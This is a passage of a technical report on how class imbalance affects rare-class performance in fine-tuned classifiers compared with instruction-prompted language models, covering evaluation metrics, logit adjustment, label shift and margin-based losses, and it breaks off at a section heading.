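# Class imbalance and rare classes: fine-tuned classifiers compared with instruction-prompted language models

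## What class imbalance is and how rare-class performance is measured

A classifier assigns each input to one or more categories, or classes, from a fixed list. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and those examples are seldom divided evenly among the classes. Class imbalance means that some classes have many more training examples than others. For example, fraudulent payments are much rarer than honest ones, and rare diseases appear in few hospital records. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rare cases are often the ones that matter most.

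In an invented dataset of 1,000 messages to a bank, 10 report a fraud and 990 concern something else. The rare class is "fraud report" and the frequent class is "ordinary". The class prior of a fraud report, meaning its share of the examples, is 1%. The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, is 990/10 = 99. Real datasets commonly have ratios from 10 to more than 1,000, according to *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yuan, 2026). In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) trained a classifier of attack types on the Global Terrorism Database. The training portion has 83,710 bombings and 613 hijackings, a ratio of about 137.

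A long-tailed distribution is an imbalance with a few frequent classes (head classes) and many rare ones (tail classes). Suppose the bank's staff sort the same 1,000 messages by topic into three big classes, with 350, 250 and 150 messages, and 25 small ones with 10 each, one of which is fraud reports. The imbalance ratio drops to 35, but a quarter of all messages now belong to classes with only ten examples. An imbalance can exist between just two classes, but a long tail, as described in *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024), needs many small classes of slowly declining size that together hold a substantial amount of data, say 20% or 60% of what the frequent classes hold.

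### Fine-tuning and instruction prompting

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, whose developers have already trained it on a large general collection of text or images. BERT, a text model from Google that learned from books and Wikipedia, is the usual example. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, follow the standard recipe: add a simple classification layer on top of BERT, then train all the weights together on the task's labelled examples. For each example the layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training then minimises a loss, usually cross-entropy, over the n labelled examples:

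L = −(1/n) × Σ log(probability the model gives to the correct label)

The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes which change in the weights would lower the loss on that batch, makes a small change in that direction and repeats with the next batch. Only 10 of the 1,000 terms in the bank's summed loss come from fraud reports. If each batch holds 32 random messages, nearly three batches in four contain no fraud report at all. The class prior also enters the trained classifier's scores through the summed loss.

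When an item can carry several labels at once, the classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. Meher's classifier predicts an attack type whenever that type's probability exceeds 0.5. Larger models can also be fine-tuned. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) trains a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to write out the name of the correct class. That model still counts as a fine-tuned classifier because training on labelled examples of the task changed its weights.

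Instruction prompting does not change the model's weights. The model's developers have already trained it to follow written instructions, so the user writes a prompt that says what to decide, names and defines each label, and includes the item to classify. The model then either writes a label, which a program matches against the list, or returns a probability for every label, and the program picks the highest. A zero-shot prompt contains no labelled examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a handful. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the predictors of 24 published papers with a prompted model and wrote each prompt from the paper's own material, quoting its label definitions word for word. For the bank, a prompt might define a fraud report as a message in which a customer complains that someone else has used the account, without including the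 numbers 990 and 10.

This report examines the claim that fine-tuned classifiers do worse on rare classes than on frequent ones, and that this gap is smaller for prompted models.

There is broad support for the claim that fine-tuned classifiers can score well overall while failing on groups with little data. Gao and colleagues describe this pattern, and *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports the same for large language models fine-tuned on a realistic mix of labels. The evidence on prompted models is less settled. The survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) describes large pretrained image-and-text models as inherently robust to shifts in class distribution, but lists as an open question whether prompting can handle a long tail without additional training data.

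A model whose performance drops less from frequent to rare classes can still be the worse model. Suppose a fine-tuned classifier recognises 95% of the items in a frequent class and 60% of those in a rare one, while a prompted model recognises 70% and 50%. The prompted model loses 20 points and the fine-tuned classifier loses 35, but the prompted model does worse on both classes. This is a realistic concern because prompted models often start from a lower level. The one that Šuppa and Kopčan used matched the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, and on only 4 of the 38 where that method had trained on the paper's own labelled data. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons as favouring fine-tuned models for text classification once labelled data is plentiful.

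A rare class may also be hard because its definition is vague or because its concept is rare in the pretraining data too. A prompted model can score lower on such a class without any exposure to the task's imbalance.

### Precision, recall and the averages

Accuracy, the share of items a classifier gets right, is a poor measure of performance when classes are imbalanced. A program that labels all the bank's messages "ordinary" is right 990 times out of 1,000, an accuracy of 99%, but it misses every fraud report.

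Another filter flags 12 messages as fraud reports, 6 of them correctly. It misses 4 real reports and correctly lets the other 984 messages through, so its accuracy is (6 + 984)/1,000, again 99%. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the class, here 6/12 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the class's items that the classifier flags, here 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. It equals twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the false alarms and the misses, here 12/(12 + 6 + 4) = 0.55.

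Each class has its own F1, and there are two common ways to combine them. Micro-F1 pools the correct flags, false alarms and misses of all classes before computing a single score, so frequent classes dominate it. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (Opitz, 2024) shows that micro-F1 equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label, because each error is then a false alarm for one class and a miss for another. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so each class counts equally. The filter's F1 on ordinary messages is 0.995, so its macro-F1 is (0.55 + 0.995)/2 = 0.77.

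AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a classifier that scores each item ranks rare items above the others. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of items outside the class that the classifier wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold changes. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses AUC as one minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at each rare item's score in turn. If 3 ordinary messages outscore each of the six fraud reports the filter caught, and 150 outscore each of the four it missed, the average false-positive rate is (6 × 3 + 4 × 150)/(10 × 990) = 0.06 and the AUC is 0.94. A randomly chosen fraud report therefore outscores a randomly chosen ordinary message 94% of the time.

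| Measure | Always "ordinary" | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and micro-F1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Precision on fraud reports | none flagged | 0.50 |
| Recall on fraud reports | 0 | 0.60 |
| F1 on fraud reports | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Macro-F1 distinguishes the two programs where accuracy cannot, but some papers use the name for a different formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. On the bank's filter the two formulas give 0.770 and 0.772, but Opitz cites a proof that they can differ by as much as 0.5. Macro-F1 and micro-F1 can also favour opposite behaviour. If a classifier cannot recognise a rare label at all, never predicting that label gives the best micro-F1 and always predicting it gives the best macro-F1, according to the analysis in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014).

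Researchers disagree about using AUC for imbalanced data. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) argue that under heavy imbalance, much of the area can come from false-positive rates too high to be practical, and they recommend considering the area under the precision-recall curve. McDermott and colleagues reject the common belief that the precision-recall area is generally better in such cases. They prove that AUC rewards correcting any ranking mistake equally, while the precision-recall area gives more credit for correcting mistakes among the highest-scoring items, and they conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter most. The bank's staff will read only the flagged messages, so the top of the ranking matters most for the bank. Half the filter's flags are wrong despite its high AUC of 0.94.

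### How prevalence moves precision

Precision depends steeply on how common the class is in the test set. Call that share the prevalence, p, and let r be the classifier's recall and f its false-positive rate. A share p of all items belongs to the class, and the classifier flags a fraction r of these, which gives rp correct flags per item tested. The remaining 1 − p do not belong, and the classifier flags a fraction f of them, which gives f(1 − p) false alarms. Hence

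precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Brabec and colleagues obtain the same expression from Bayes' theorem. For a class with p = 0.01, a classifier with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 has a precision of 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15. Among 10,000 messages, it would find 90 of the 100 fraud reports and raise 495 false alarms. On a test set that is half fraud reports, the same classifier would have a precision of about 0.95.

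F1 inherits the dependence, and so does macro-F1. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the exact relation for F-scores. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUC do not change with prevalence, apart from sampling noise. A test set's balance can therefore reverse the order of two systems, as Brabec and colleagues demonstrate for F1. The reversal is easy to reproduce with the strong-looking classifier, which flags freely, and a cautious one with r = 0.6 and f = 0.005:

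| System | F1 at 1% prevalence | F1 at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Flags freely (r = 0.9, f = 0.05) | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Cautious (r = 0.6, f = 0.005) | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The ranking of the two systems changes at a prevalence of about 8%. A fine-tuned classifier trained on data with 1% fraud reports may well assign the fraud label cautiously, while a prompted model with no information about how rare fraud is may assign it freely. If so, the prompted model would score better on a balanced test set and the fine-tuned classifier on one with the natural class proportions, even though neither system has changed.

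For Danish offensive-language detection, *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs for Low-Resource Offensive Language* (2026) reports a best fine-tuned F1 of 0.84 on balanced data and 0.62 at the corpus's natural 13% share of offensive text. A drop of that size need not mean that the classifier got worse. If a classifier's recall stays at 0.84 and its false-positive rate at 0.16, its F1 still falls from 0.84 to 0.58. One of the fine-tuned models in the study, ScandiBERT, got its balanced score by labelling everything offensive, which yields an F1 of 0.67 when half the items are offensive and 0.23 when 13% are.

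Conventions differ between fields, which makes results hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues note that studies of long-tailed image recognition usually train on skewed data and test on balanced sets. On a balanced test set, accuracy equals average recall across classes, and researchers often add separate scores for classes with more than 100 training images, 20 to 100, and fewer than 20. Research on imbalanced data in general tends to keep the imbalance in the test set and report measures such as macro-F1.

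### The trouble with ten test items

If the bank's 1,000 messages are the test set, recall on the ten fraud reports can change only in steps of 0.1. Catching one more report raises the filter's F1 on fraud from 0.55 to 0.61 and its macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.80, but raises its accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Lam and colleagues give formulas for the uncertainty in an F1 score, based on the number of items that either belong to the class or received its label, which is 16 for the filter. Their Wilson indirect method, which behaves well on small samples, puts the 95% confidence interval for the filter's F1 at roughly 0.31 to 0.76. A rival system with an F1 of 0.70 on the same messages might be much better or no better. The uncertainty is still considerable with 87 rare items. On a test set with that many, a fine-tuned BERT that searched forum posts for suggestions had an F1 of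 0.740, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.80. These intervals apply to one system at a time, so comparing two systems on the same items requires a method that accounts for the shared test set.

Errors on the frequent class also make macro-F1 noisy, because a few more false alarms can sharply lower a rare class's precision. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) stresses this weakness. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) treats macro-F1 as unstable because several categories have few test items, and uses micro-F1 as its primary measure instead. Micro-F1 is steadier, but the frequent categories dominate it, so it is poorly suited to answering questions about rare classes.

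Brabec and colleagues recommend estimating recall and the false-positive rate from every available test item, then using the formula to compute precision at any prevalence of interest. The common alternative is to discard items until the test set has the desired balance. They tried this with an image classifier for agamas, a kind of lizard, by cutting the frequent class down to a random subset 30 times. The resulting precision-recall curves varied widely, even though each subset held 5,000 images. Keeping all the items makes the estimate of the false-positive rate more stable, but the estimate of recall still depends only on the rare items, and only more labelled examples of the rare class can improve it.

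## How label frequency becomes part of a fine-tuned classifier's decision

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages to the bank, 100 are fraud reports and 9,900 are ordinary, which is the usual mix. In this set, 20% of the fraud reports mention a payment the customer does not recognise, and 1% of the ordinary messages do too, because people forget what they bought. Such a mention is 20 times as common in fraud reports, so it is strong evidence of fraud. But of the 119 messages that contain it, 99 are ordinary and only 20 are fraud reports. A classifier with no other evidence should give fraud a probability of 20/119, about 17%, and label all 119 messages "ordinary".

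Cross-entropy training pushes a classifier towards exactly that probability. If the classifier cannot tell the 119 messages apart, it has to give them all the same fraud probability q, and together they add

−20 log q − 99 log(1 − q)

to the summed loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives 20/q = 99/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest at q = 20/119, the share of fraud reports in the group. The same calculation works for any group of similar inputs and any number of classes. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the softmax output for class y therefore approaches p(y|x), the probability that an input x belongs to y. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, build their analysis on this reading of the softmax.

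Bayes' theorem splits that probability into two factors:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) × π_y

Here p(x|y) is how common inputs like x are within class y, and π_y is the class prior. Softmax probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so taking logarithms gives the logit itself:

f_y(x) = log p(x|y) + log π_y + c(x)

The last term is the same for every class, so it cannot change which class is chosen. The middle term is the logarithm of the class's training frequency, and it is part of the class's score for every input.

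For a message with the suspicious phrase, the evidence raises the fraud logit by log 20 = 3.0 relative to the ordinary one, and the prior lowers it by log 99 = 4.6. The fraud logit ends up 1.6 lower, which gives fraud odds of 20 to 99. With equal priors, the odds would be 20 to 1 and the fraud probability 95%. With a prior of 1%, the classifier chooses fraud only when the evidence favours it by more than 99 to 1. A message whose wording favours fraud by 10,000 to 1 is labelled fraud under either prior, and the label differs only when the evidence favours fraud by less than 99 to 1.

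In a task with many classes, the head start of the largest class over the smallest is the logarithm of the imbalance ratio. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) includes an image dataset with a ratio of 50,550, which gives a head start of 10.8. For yes-or-no decisions about which codes belong in a patient record, *AdaPCLA* (2026) writes the ideal logit of each code as the log of the evidence ratio plus log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of cases that carry the code. If every code appears in 10% of cases, the dataset is balanced across its labels, but each code still starts at −2.2, which tilts every decision towards "no".

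### How training puts the prior there

Zhu and colleagues trace the preference to the weight updates. Each example of a class pushes that class's score up, in proportion to one minus the probability the classifier already gives the class. Each example of another class pushes the score down, in proportion to that probability. When training starts on the bank's original 1,000 messages, both classes have a probability of about one half. The upward pushes on the fraud score from the ten fraud reports therefore add up to about 5, and the downward pushes from the 990 ordinary messages add up to about 495.

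An output layer usually adds a constant to each class's score. The two forces on this constant balance only when the fraud probabilities over all 1,000 messages add up to 10, which makes the average fraud probability 1%, the same as the class prior.

Networks seem to learn this average first. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found an early phase of training in which a network's outputs match the label distribution and ignore the input. They proved that this phase must occur in deep linear networks, a simplified kind that can be solved exactly, if the input layer has constant terms. They also observed it in convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, and in people who practised the same category task over three days. Their main experiments used squared error rather than cross-entropy,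 but the best constant answer is the same under both losses. For the bank, that answer is a 1% chance of fraud for every message.

### Taking the prior out again

If the training frequency is one term in a sum, it can be subtracted. Menon and colleagues call this logit adjustment and give two versions. The first leaves training alone and changes only the final choice, which becomes the class with the highest value of

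f_y(x) − τ log π_y

With τ = 1, this removes the prior exactly if the softmax probabilities are correct. For the suspicious messages, dividing each probability by its class prior gives 0.168/0.01 = 16.8 for fraud and 0.832/0.99 = 0.84 for ordinary. The ratio is again 20 to 1, so the label changes to fraud.

The second version puts the prior into the loss:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y(x) + τ log π_y) / Σ exp(f_k(x) + τ log π_k) ]

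where y is the correct class and the sum runs over all classes k. During training the formula itself supplies the 4.6 points against fraud, so the network's own logits need to carry only the evidence. They settle at a lead of 3.0 for fraud on the suspicious messages. After training, the user drops the added term and picks the highest logit as usual.

Menon and colleagues warn against using both versions at once, because the second subtraction would distort probabilities that are already balanced. In the example, it would give the suspicious messages fraud odds of 1,980 to 1. Worse, the classifier would also label a message as fraud when its wording was 50 times more typical of ordinary business.

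The adjustment includes a strength τ because real networks do not output exact probabilities. If they did, a classifier's average probability for a class over its training data would equal the class's share of that data. Zhu and colleagues checked this on image classifiers trained with the ordinary loss. On a version of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, thinned to an imbalance ratio of 100, the average probability of the rare classes fell 72% short of their share on average. On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed set of 1,000 classes, the shortfall was 13%. These networks therefore favored frequent classes more than the derivation predicts, and subtracting log π_y once may not be enough. The researchers also compared strengths from 1.1 to 1.6 for the loss version on Places-LT, a long-tailed set of scene photographs, and 1.3 gave the best average recall.

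### Right for accuracy, wrong for other goals

The original preference for "ordinary" is still justified, because labelling the 119 suspicious messages "ordinary" causes 20 errors, while labelling them "fraud" causes 99. The classifier that follows the prior is the most accurate one possible as long as new messages have the same mix of labels as the training data and all errors count equally.

Flagging the 119 messages is the better choice if each class counts equally. Menon and colleagues use the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each class. Flagging the messages raises recall on fraud by 20 points and lowers recall on ordinary messages by one point, so the balanced error falls by 9.5 points while accuracy drops by 0.8. The balanced error is lowest when the classifier always picks the class with the highest p(x|y), the likelihood of the input under that class, regardless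 of the class prior.

Macro-F1 also gives each class equal weight, but it does not lead to the same choice. In 10,000 messages, the filter from the previous section catches 60 fraud reports and raises 60 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.55 on fraud. If it also flagged all the suspicious messages it now lets through, it would catch 80 reports with 159 false alarms, and its F1 would drop to 0.47. Flagging a group of messages raises F1 only if the share of real reports in the group exceeds half the current F1. Here that share is 17%, below the 27% needed. A study that removes the prior and then reports macro-F1 may therefore make a reasonable correction look useless.

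In *AutoTail-BSFGM*, Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026) fine-tuned Chinese language models to sort scholarly paper titles into 13 fields, partially correcting for class frequency in the loss. On held-out titles, average recall across the fields was 1.22 points higher than the uncorrected model's, while accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. Their method also included training against small adversarial changes to the input, so the correction may not explain the whole gain in recall.

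### When the mix changes

The training prior can also go out of date. In label shift, the class proportions change between training and use, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the detector reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. Lipton, Wang and Smola suspect that the true rate is higher, because the detector still uses an "obsolete prior" and should underestimate pneumonia in doubtful cases.

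Their method estimates the new rate without any new labels. A classifier flags a share rp + f(1 − p) of patients, where r is its recall, f is its false-positive rate and p is the prevalence. Under label shift r and f stay fixed, so p is the only unknown. Suppose the detector's recall is 0.6 and its false-positive rate is 0.0004, which fits the 0.1% it flagged in the autumn. The 5% it flags in January implies a prevalence of (0.05 − 0.0004)/(0.6 − 0.0004), or about 8.3%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations built from the model's confusion matrix.

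Once the new class proportions are known, adding log(new prior/old prior) to each class's logit corrects the classifier for the change. Zhu and colleagues prove this for any pair of priors, and logit adjustment with τ = 1 is the case where the new prior is equal for all classes. For the pneumonia detector, the evidence needed to predict pneumonia drops from 999:1 to about 11:1. The correction fails if the inputs within a class have also changed, for instance because the hospital bought a different X-ray machine.

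*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* tested how much an outdated prior matters in practice by resampling the test sets of five public text datasets into new class proportions. It compared DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, fine-tuned on each task, with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for labels the user describes, without training on the task. The researchers set each system's confidence threshold to accept about 80% of its answers, then measured the error rate among those accepted. Averaged over 200 moderately shifted test sets, DeBERTa's error rate moved by at most 0.3 points on any dataset. Jev's moved from 3.1% to 3.9% on a question-type task and from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial sentiment. Under stronger shifts, the reliability of Jev's confidence fell more than DeBERTa's on all five datasets.

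The learned prior did not make the fine-tuned classifier the more fragile of the two. That result fits the derivation if most test items carried evidence strong enough to outweigh either prior. It is weaker evidence about rare classes, because the study measured confidence and errors pooled over all classes, and a large loss of recall on one small class would barely change these measures. The fine-tuned model has one advantage when the class mix changes, because its owner knows the old prior. For Jev, the study had to substitute the model's average prediction on a set of development examples.

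### A prior learned from wrong labels

One study suggests that fine-tuned models can also learn a skew that exists only because of labelling errors. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, examined four datasets that ask whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They had large language models relabel a sample of 640 test items without giving them any examples. Two of the researchers judged every item on which the models disagreed with the original label. Between 6% and 21% of the labels in each dataset's sample were wrong.

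Correcting the labels changed the ranking of nine models. The AUC of GPT-4, prompted without examples, rose from 0.81 on the original labels to 0.93 on the corrected ones. The AUC of a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the uncorrected kind of label fell from 0.84 to 0.80, and it dropped from second place to eighth. The paper's appendix gives a learned prior as a plausible explanation. Among items whose original label was right, 36% were consistent, and DeBERTa predicted "consistent" for 35%. Among the mislabelled items, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa predicted "consistent" for only 36%.

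A skewed prior fits those percentages and could explain DeBERTa's small loss of accuracy, from 0.76 to 0.73. It explains the drop in AUC less well, because adding the same constant to every item's score leaves their order unchanged, and AUC depends only on that order. Either the model learned a different prior for each of the four datasets, whose shares of consistent items ranged from 11% to 53%, or it learned the annotators' particular mistakes. The second explanation has some support, since annotators had originally labelled 42% of the mislabelled items consistent, not far from DeBERTa's 36%.

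The comparison also favours the prompted models. The researchers rechecked only the items on which a combination of GPT-4 and PaLM2, a Google model, disagreed with the original label, so a correction could only move a label towards that combination's answer. Llama 3 and Mistral, which had no part in choosing the items, improved too, by 0.09 to 0.11 AUC. The case is good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit the faults of their training labels, but only suggestive evidence that the inherited fault was a class prior.

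### Errors that remain without the prior

When the classes are simple and the rare one still has plenty of examples, the prior can be the only problem. Menon and colleagues drew 10,000 points from two bell-shaped clouds in the plane, with 5% of the points (about 500) from the rare cloud. A straight line was enough to separate the clouds, and logit adjustment brought the balanced error close to the theoretical minimum.

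Photographs are a harder case for logit adjustment. On CIFAR-100 thinned to an imbalance ratio of 100, the better version of the method cut the balanced error only from 61.6% to 56.1%. Much of the remaining error would occur with balanced data too, so the gap between frequent and rare classes is more informative. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment with an image-augmentation method on the same kind of data and still got 62.4% accuracy on the frequent classes and 26.1% on the rare ones. The benchmark's makers thin the classes in the order of their numbers, so the rare classes are not rare because they are hard.

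Zhu and colleagues found a related pattern in a classifier trained on ImageNet-LT with the ordinary loss. Recall on frequent classes was high on both training and test images, but recall on rare classes was nearly half as high on test images as on training images. The prior adds the same amount to a class's logit on both sets of images, so the drop must start with weaker evidence on the test images.

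The derivation assumed that a classifier can learn p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, equally well for every class. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) identifies this as the weak point of logit adjustment, which assumes that each class's inputs are distributed the same way in training and in use. When a class has few examples, its training inputs may not resemble later ones, and adding a constant to a logit cannot correct that. Ten fraud reports are enough to estimate the 1% prior to within a factor of about two, but they cover only a few of the ways customers describe fraud.

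## Why a few examples of a rare class do not generalise

The drop in rare-class recall between training images and new ones is an example of overfitting, or doing better on training data than on new data. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) used a model simple enough to solve exactly to work out how overfitting affects a frequent class and a rare one.

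### Two clouds of points

Each input in the model is a list of d numbers, its features. Inputs from the rare class scatter around a centre μ, and inputs from the frequent class scatter around the opposite point, −μ. The scatter is normally distributed with a variance of one in every direction. The classifier is a straight cut through this space:

f(x) = ⟨x, β⟩ + β₀

The direction β has length one, and the offset β₀ shifts the decision boundary along β. The classifier predicts the rare class when the logit f(x) is positive. An input's logit margin is f(x) if it belongs to the rare class and −f(x) if it belongs to the frequent one, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The classifier's margin, κ, is the smallest logit margin among the training examples.

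Lyu and colleagues mainly studied the cut with the largest possible κ, called the max-margin classifier or support vector machine. This classifier is also relevant to neural networks, whose last layer is usually a linear classifier. If some cut separates the training classes perfectly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss gradually turns a linear classifier towards the max-margin direction. Perfect separation is common when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples.

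The main simulation used 10,000 training examples, 15% of them from the rare class, with 4,000 features each. The centre of each class lay 1.75 from the origin. The trained classifier got every training example right. On new data, the logits of each class followed a bell curve, and part of each curve lay on the wrong side of the decision boundary. On the training data, the logits followed the same two curves, except that every example that would have fallen below the margin sat exactly on it. This affected more than half of the rare class.

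Solving the paper's equations for these settings gives a margin of 0.94. The logit margin on new inputs averages 0.67 for the rare class and 1.86 for the frequent class, with a standard deviation of one for both. About 61% of the rare training examples therefore lie on the margin, compared with 18% of the frequent ones. Recall on new data is 75% for the rare class and 97% for the frequent class.

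An ideal classifier, given both centres and the class prior, also favours the frequent class. Its recall is 90% on the rare class and 99% on the frequent one. Beyond the effect of the prior, learning from limited data therefore lowers recall by about 15 points on the rare class but only 2 on the frequent one.

Training raises an example's logit by fitting that example's own noise, so the increase does not carry over to new data. In 4,000 dimensions, the noise in one example is almost at right angles to the noise in any other, so tilting β slightly towards it can raise that example's logit to the margin while barely affecting the rest. For example, a bank's classifier might treat a mention of a cousin's wedding as a sign of fraud because one fraud report happened to include it. This is a simple form of memorisation. Lyu and colleagues note that large models tend to memorise rare-class examples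 rather than generalise from them, because these examples make up so little of the training data.

### Why the rare class bears more of the overfitting

Call the distance by which training lifts an example to reach the margin its push. Lyu and colleagues proved that the average squared push over all examples is limited to

(1 − ρ²) × d/n

where n is the number of examples and ρ is the cosine of the angle between β and the line through the two centres. A cosine of 1 would mean that the classifier had found the right direction. In the simulation ρ is 0.72, so the limit is 0.48 × 0.4, or about 0.19. The researchers describe this as a common "overfitting budget" for the two classes.

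The sum of squared pushes is limited, and the classifier gets the largest margin within that limit by moving the decision boundary towards the rare class. This reduces the push that frequent examples need and increases the push that rare ones need. Because there are far more frequent examples, the move lowers the sum of squared pushes for a given margin until the pushes in the two classes add up to the same total. With 8,500 frequent and 1,500 rare examples, the average push is then 5.7 times as large for the rare class (0.55 against 0.10). The rare class makes up 15% of the data but accounts for about 60% of the sum of squared pushes.

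On the training data, the decision boundary lies midway between the two margins, so it seems fair to both classes. Training pushed those examples away from the boundary, but new inputs get no such push. On average, new rare inputs lie 0.55 closer to the boundary than the rare training examples did, and new frequent inputs lie 0.10 closer, so the classifier misclassifies many more of the rare ones.

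Lyu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data. For text, they trained a linear classifier on the 768 features that a frozen BERT model produced from IMDb film reviews. Negative reviews were the rare class and made up 2% of the 6,377 reviews, or about 130. Truncated bell curves fitted the training logits well, and the rare class again had worse test accuracy. The pattern also appeared in image features and single-cell gene activity data. The researchers mention using a version of BERT already fine-tuned on IMDb's balanced training set, so its features may have been better than ones learned from imbalanced data.

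### Moving the cut back

Margin rebalancing requires the rare class to have a margin τ times as large as the frequent class's. Lyu and colleagues proved that this moves the decision threshold by κ(τ − 1)/(τ + 1) without changing the direction β. In the simulation, setting τ to 4.4 moves the threshold by 0.60, to the midpoint between the true class centres. This raises recall on the rare class from 75% to 90% and lowers recall on the frequent class from 97% to 90%.

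The same equations show what happens when the rare share changes but the number of examples, the number of features and the distance between the centres stay the same:

| Rare share | Cosine ρ | Rare recall, equal margins | Frequent recall, equal margins | Recall on both classes, best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 15% | 0.72 | 74.9% | 96.9% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 0.66 | 46.2% | 99.2% | 87.6% |

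Most of the excess error in this model comes from a badly placed decision threshold, which rebalancing corrects. The rest comes from the classifier's direction, which gets worse as the rare class shrinks. A classifier with the right direction would have a recall of 96% on both classes. Lyu and colleagues proved that even with the best τ, the error grows as the rare class's share of the examples falls. The best τ also depends on the number of examples per feature and the distance between the class centres, so the class prior alone does not determine the right correction.

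When classes are extremely imbalanced, rebalancing can be essential or useless. Let m be the number of rare examples per feature, and s the squared distance of each class centre from the origin. Lyu and colleagues analyse what happens as the number of features grows and the other quantities change as powers of it. If m × s grows without limit, the ordinary max-margin classifier gets nearly everything right. If m × s shrinks but m × s² grows, it misses nearly every rare input, whereas a rebalanced classifier gets both classes right. If m × s² shrinks, no choice of the rebalancing parameter τ does better than guessing.

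Rebalancing does not make the classifier's probabilities reliable either. In simulations with the best τ, the predicted probabilities became less accurate as the rare class's share fell. This is a problem for logit adjustment, which relies on accurate probabilities.

The theory covers only linear classifiers on fixed features with two classes. Lyu and colleagues expect a similar truncation with more classes. They found it in a three-class simulation and in image features but did not prove it. Fine-tuning usually changes the features as well, so the theory describes a fine-tuned model's last layer better than the whole model.

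### Building the margin into the loss

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, had earlier derived a margin for each class from its number of examples. They started from an upper bound on the error for new data, which for two classes is proportional to

1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the class sizes and γ₁ and γ₂ the margins. Sliding the cut increases one margin by as much as it reduces the other. The bound is lowest when γ₁²√n₁ = γ₂²√n₂, which makes each margin proportional to its class size to the power −1/4. With 990 ordinary messages and 10 fraud reports, the fraud margin should be 99^(1/4), or about 3.2, times as large as the other.

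To encourage such margins, their loss subtracts an amount proportional to n^(−1/4) from the logit of the correct class during training. The correct class's logit must therefore exceed the others by more on a rare example before the loss becomes small. They combined this with deferred reweighting, which weights all examples equally at first and gives rare classes more weight only in a later stage with smaller updates.

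In one test, they removed 90% of the negative reviews from the IMDb training data and trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. With ordinary training, the LSTM misclassified 70.8% of negative reviews and 2.9% of positive ones. The combined method reduced the error on negative reviews to 30.8% and raised that on positive ones to 4.9%. They also tested the two changes separately and together on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. The error was 42.9% with ordinary training, 35.4% with the new margins, 36.3% with deferred reweighting and 32.0% with both.

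The experiments support larger margins for rare classes more clearly than they support the exponent. Cao and colleagues note that a tighter bound would give an exponent of −1/3. Lyu and colleagues calculated the error itself rather than a bound, and found that the best ratio of margins grows roughly as the square root of 1/π, where π is the rare class's share. For the bank's fraud reports, with a share of 1%, that suggests a ratio nearer 10 than 3, up to a constant. Lyu and colleagues also cite a proof that training with Cao's loss does not converge to the intended ratio.

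### Why reweighting fades

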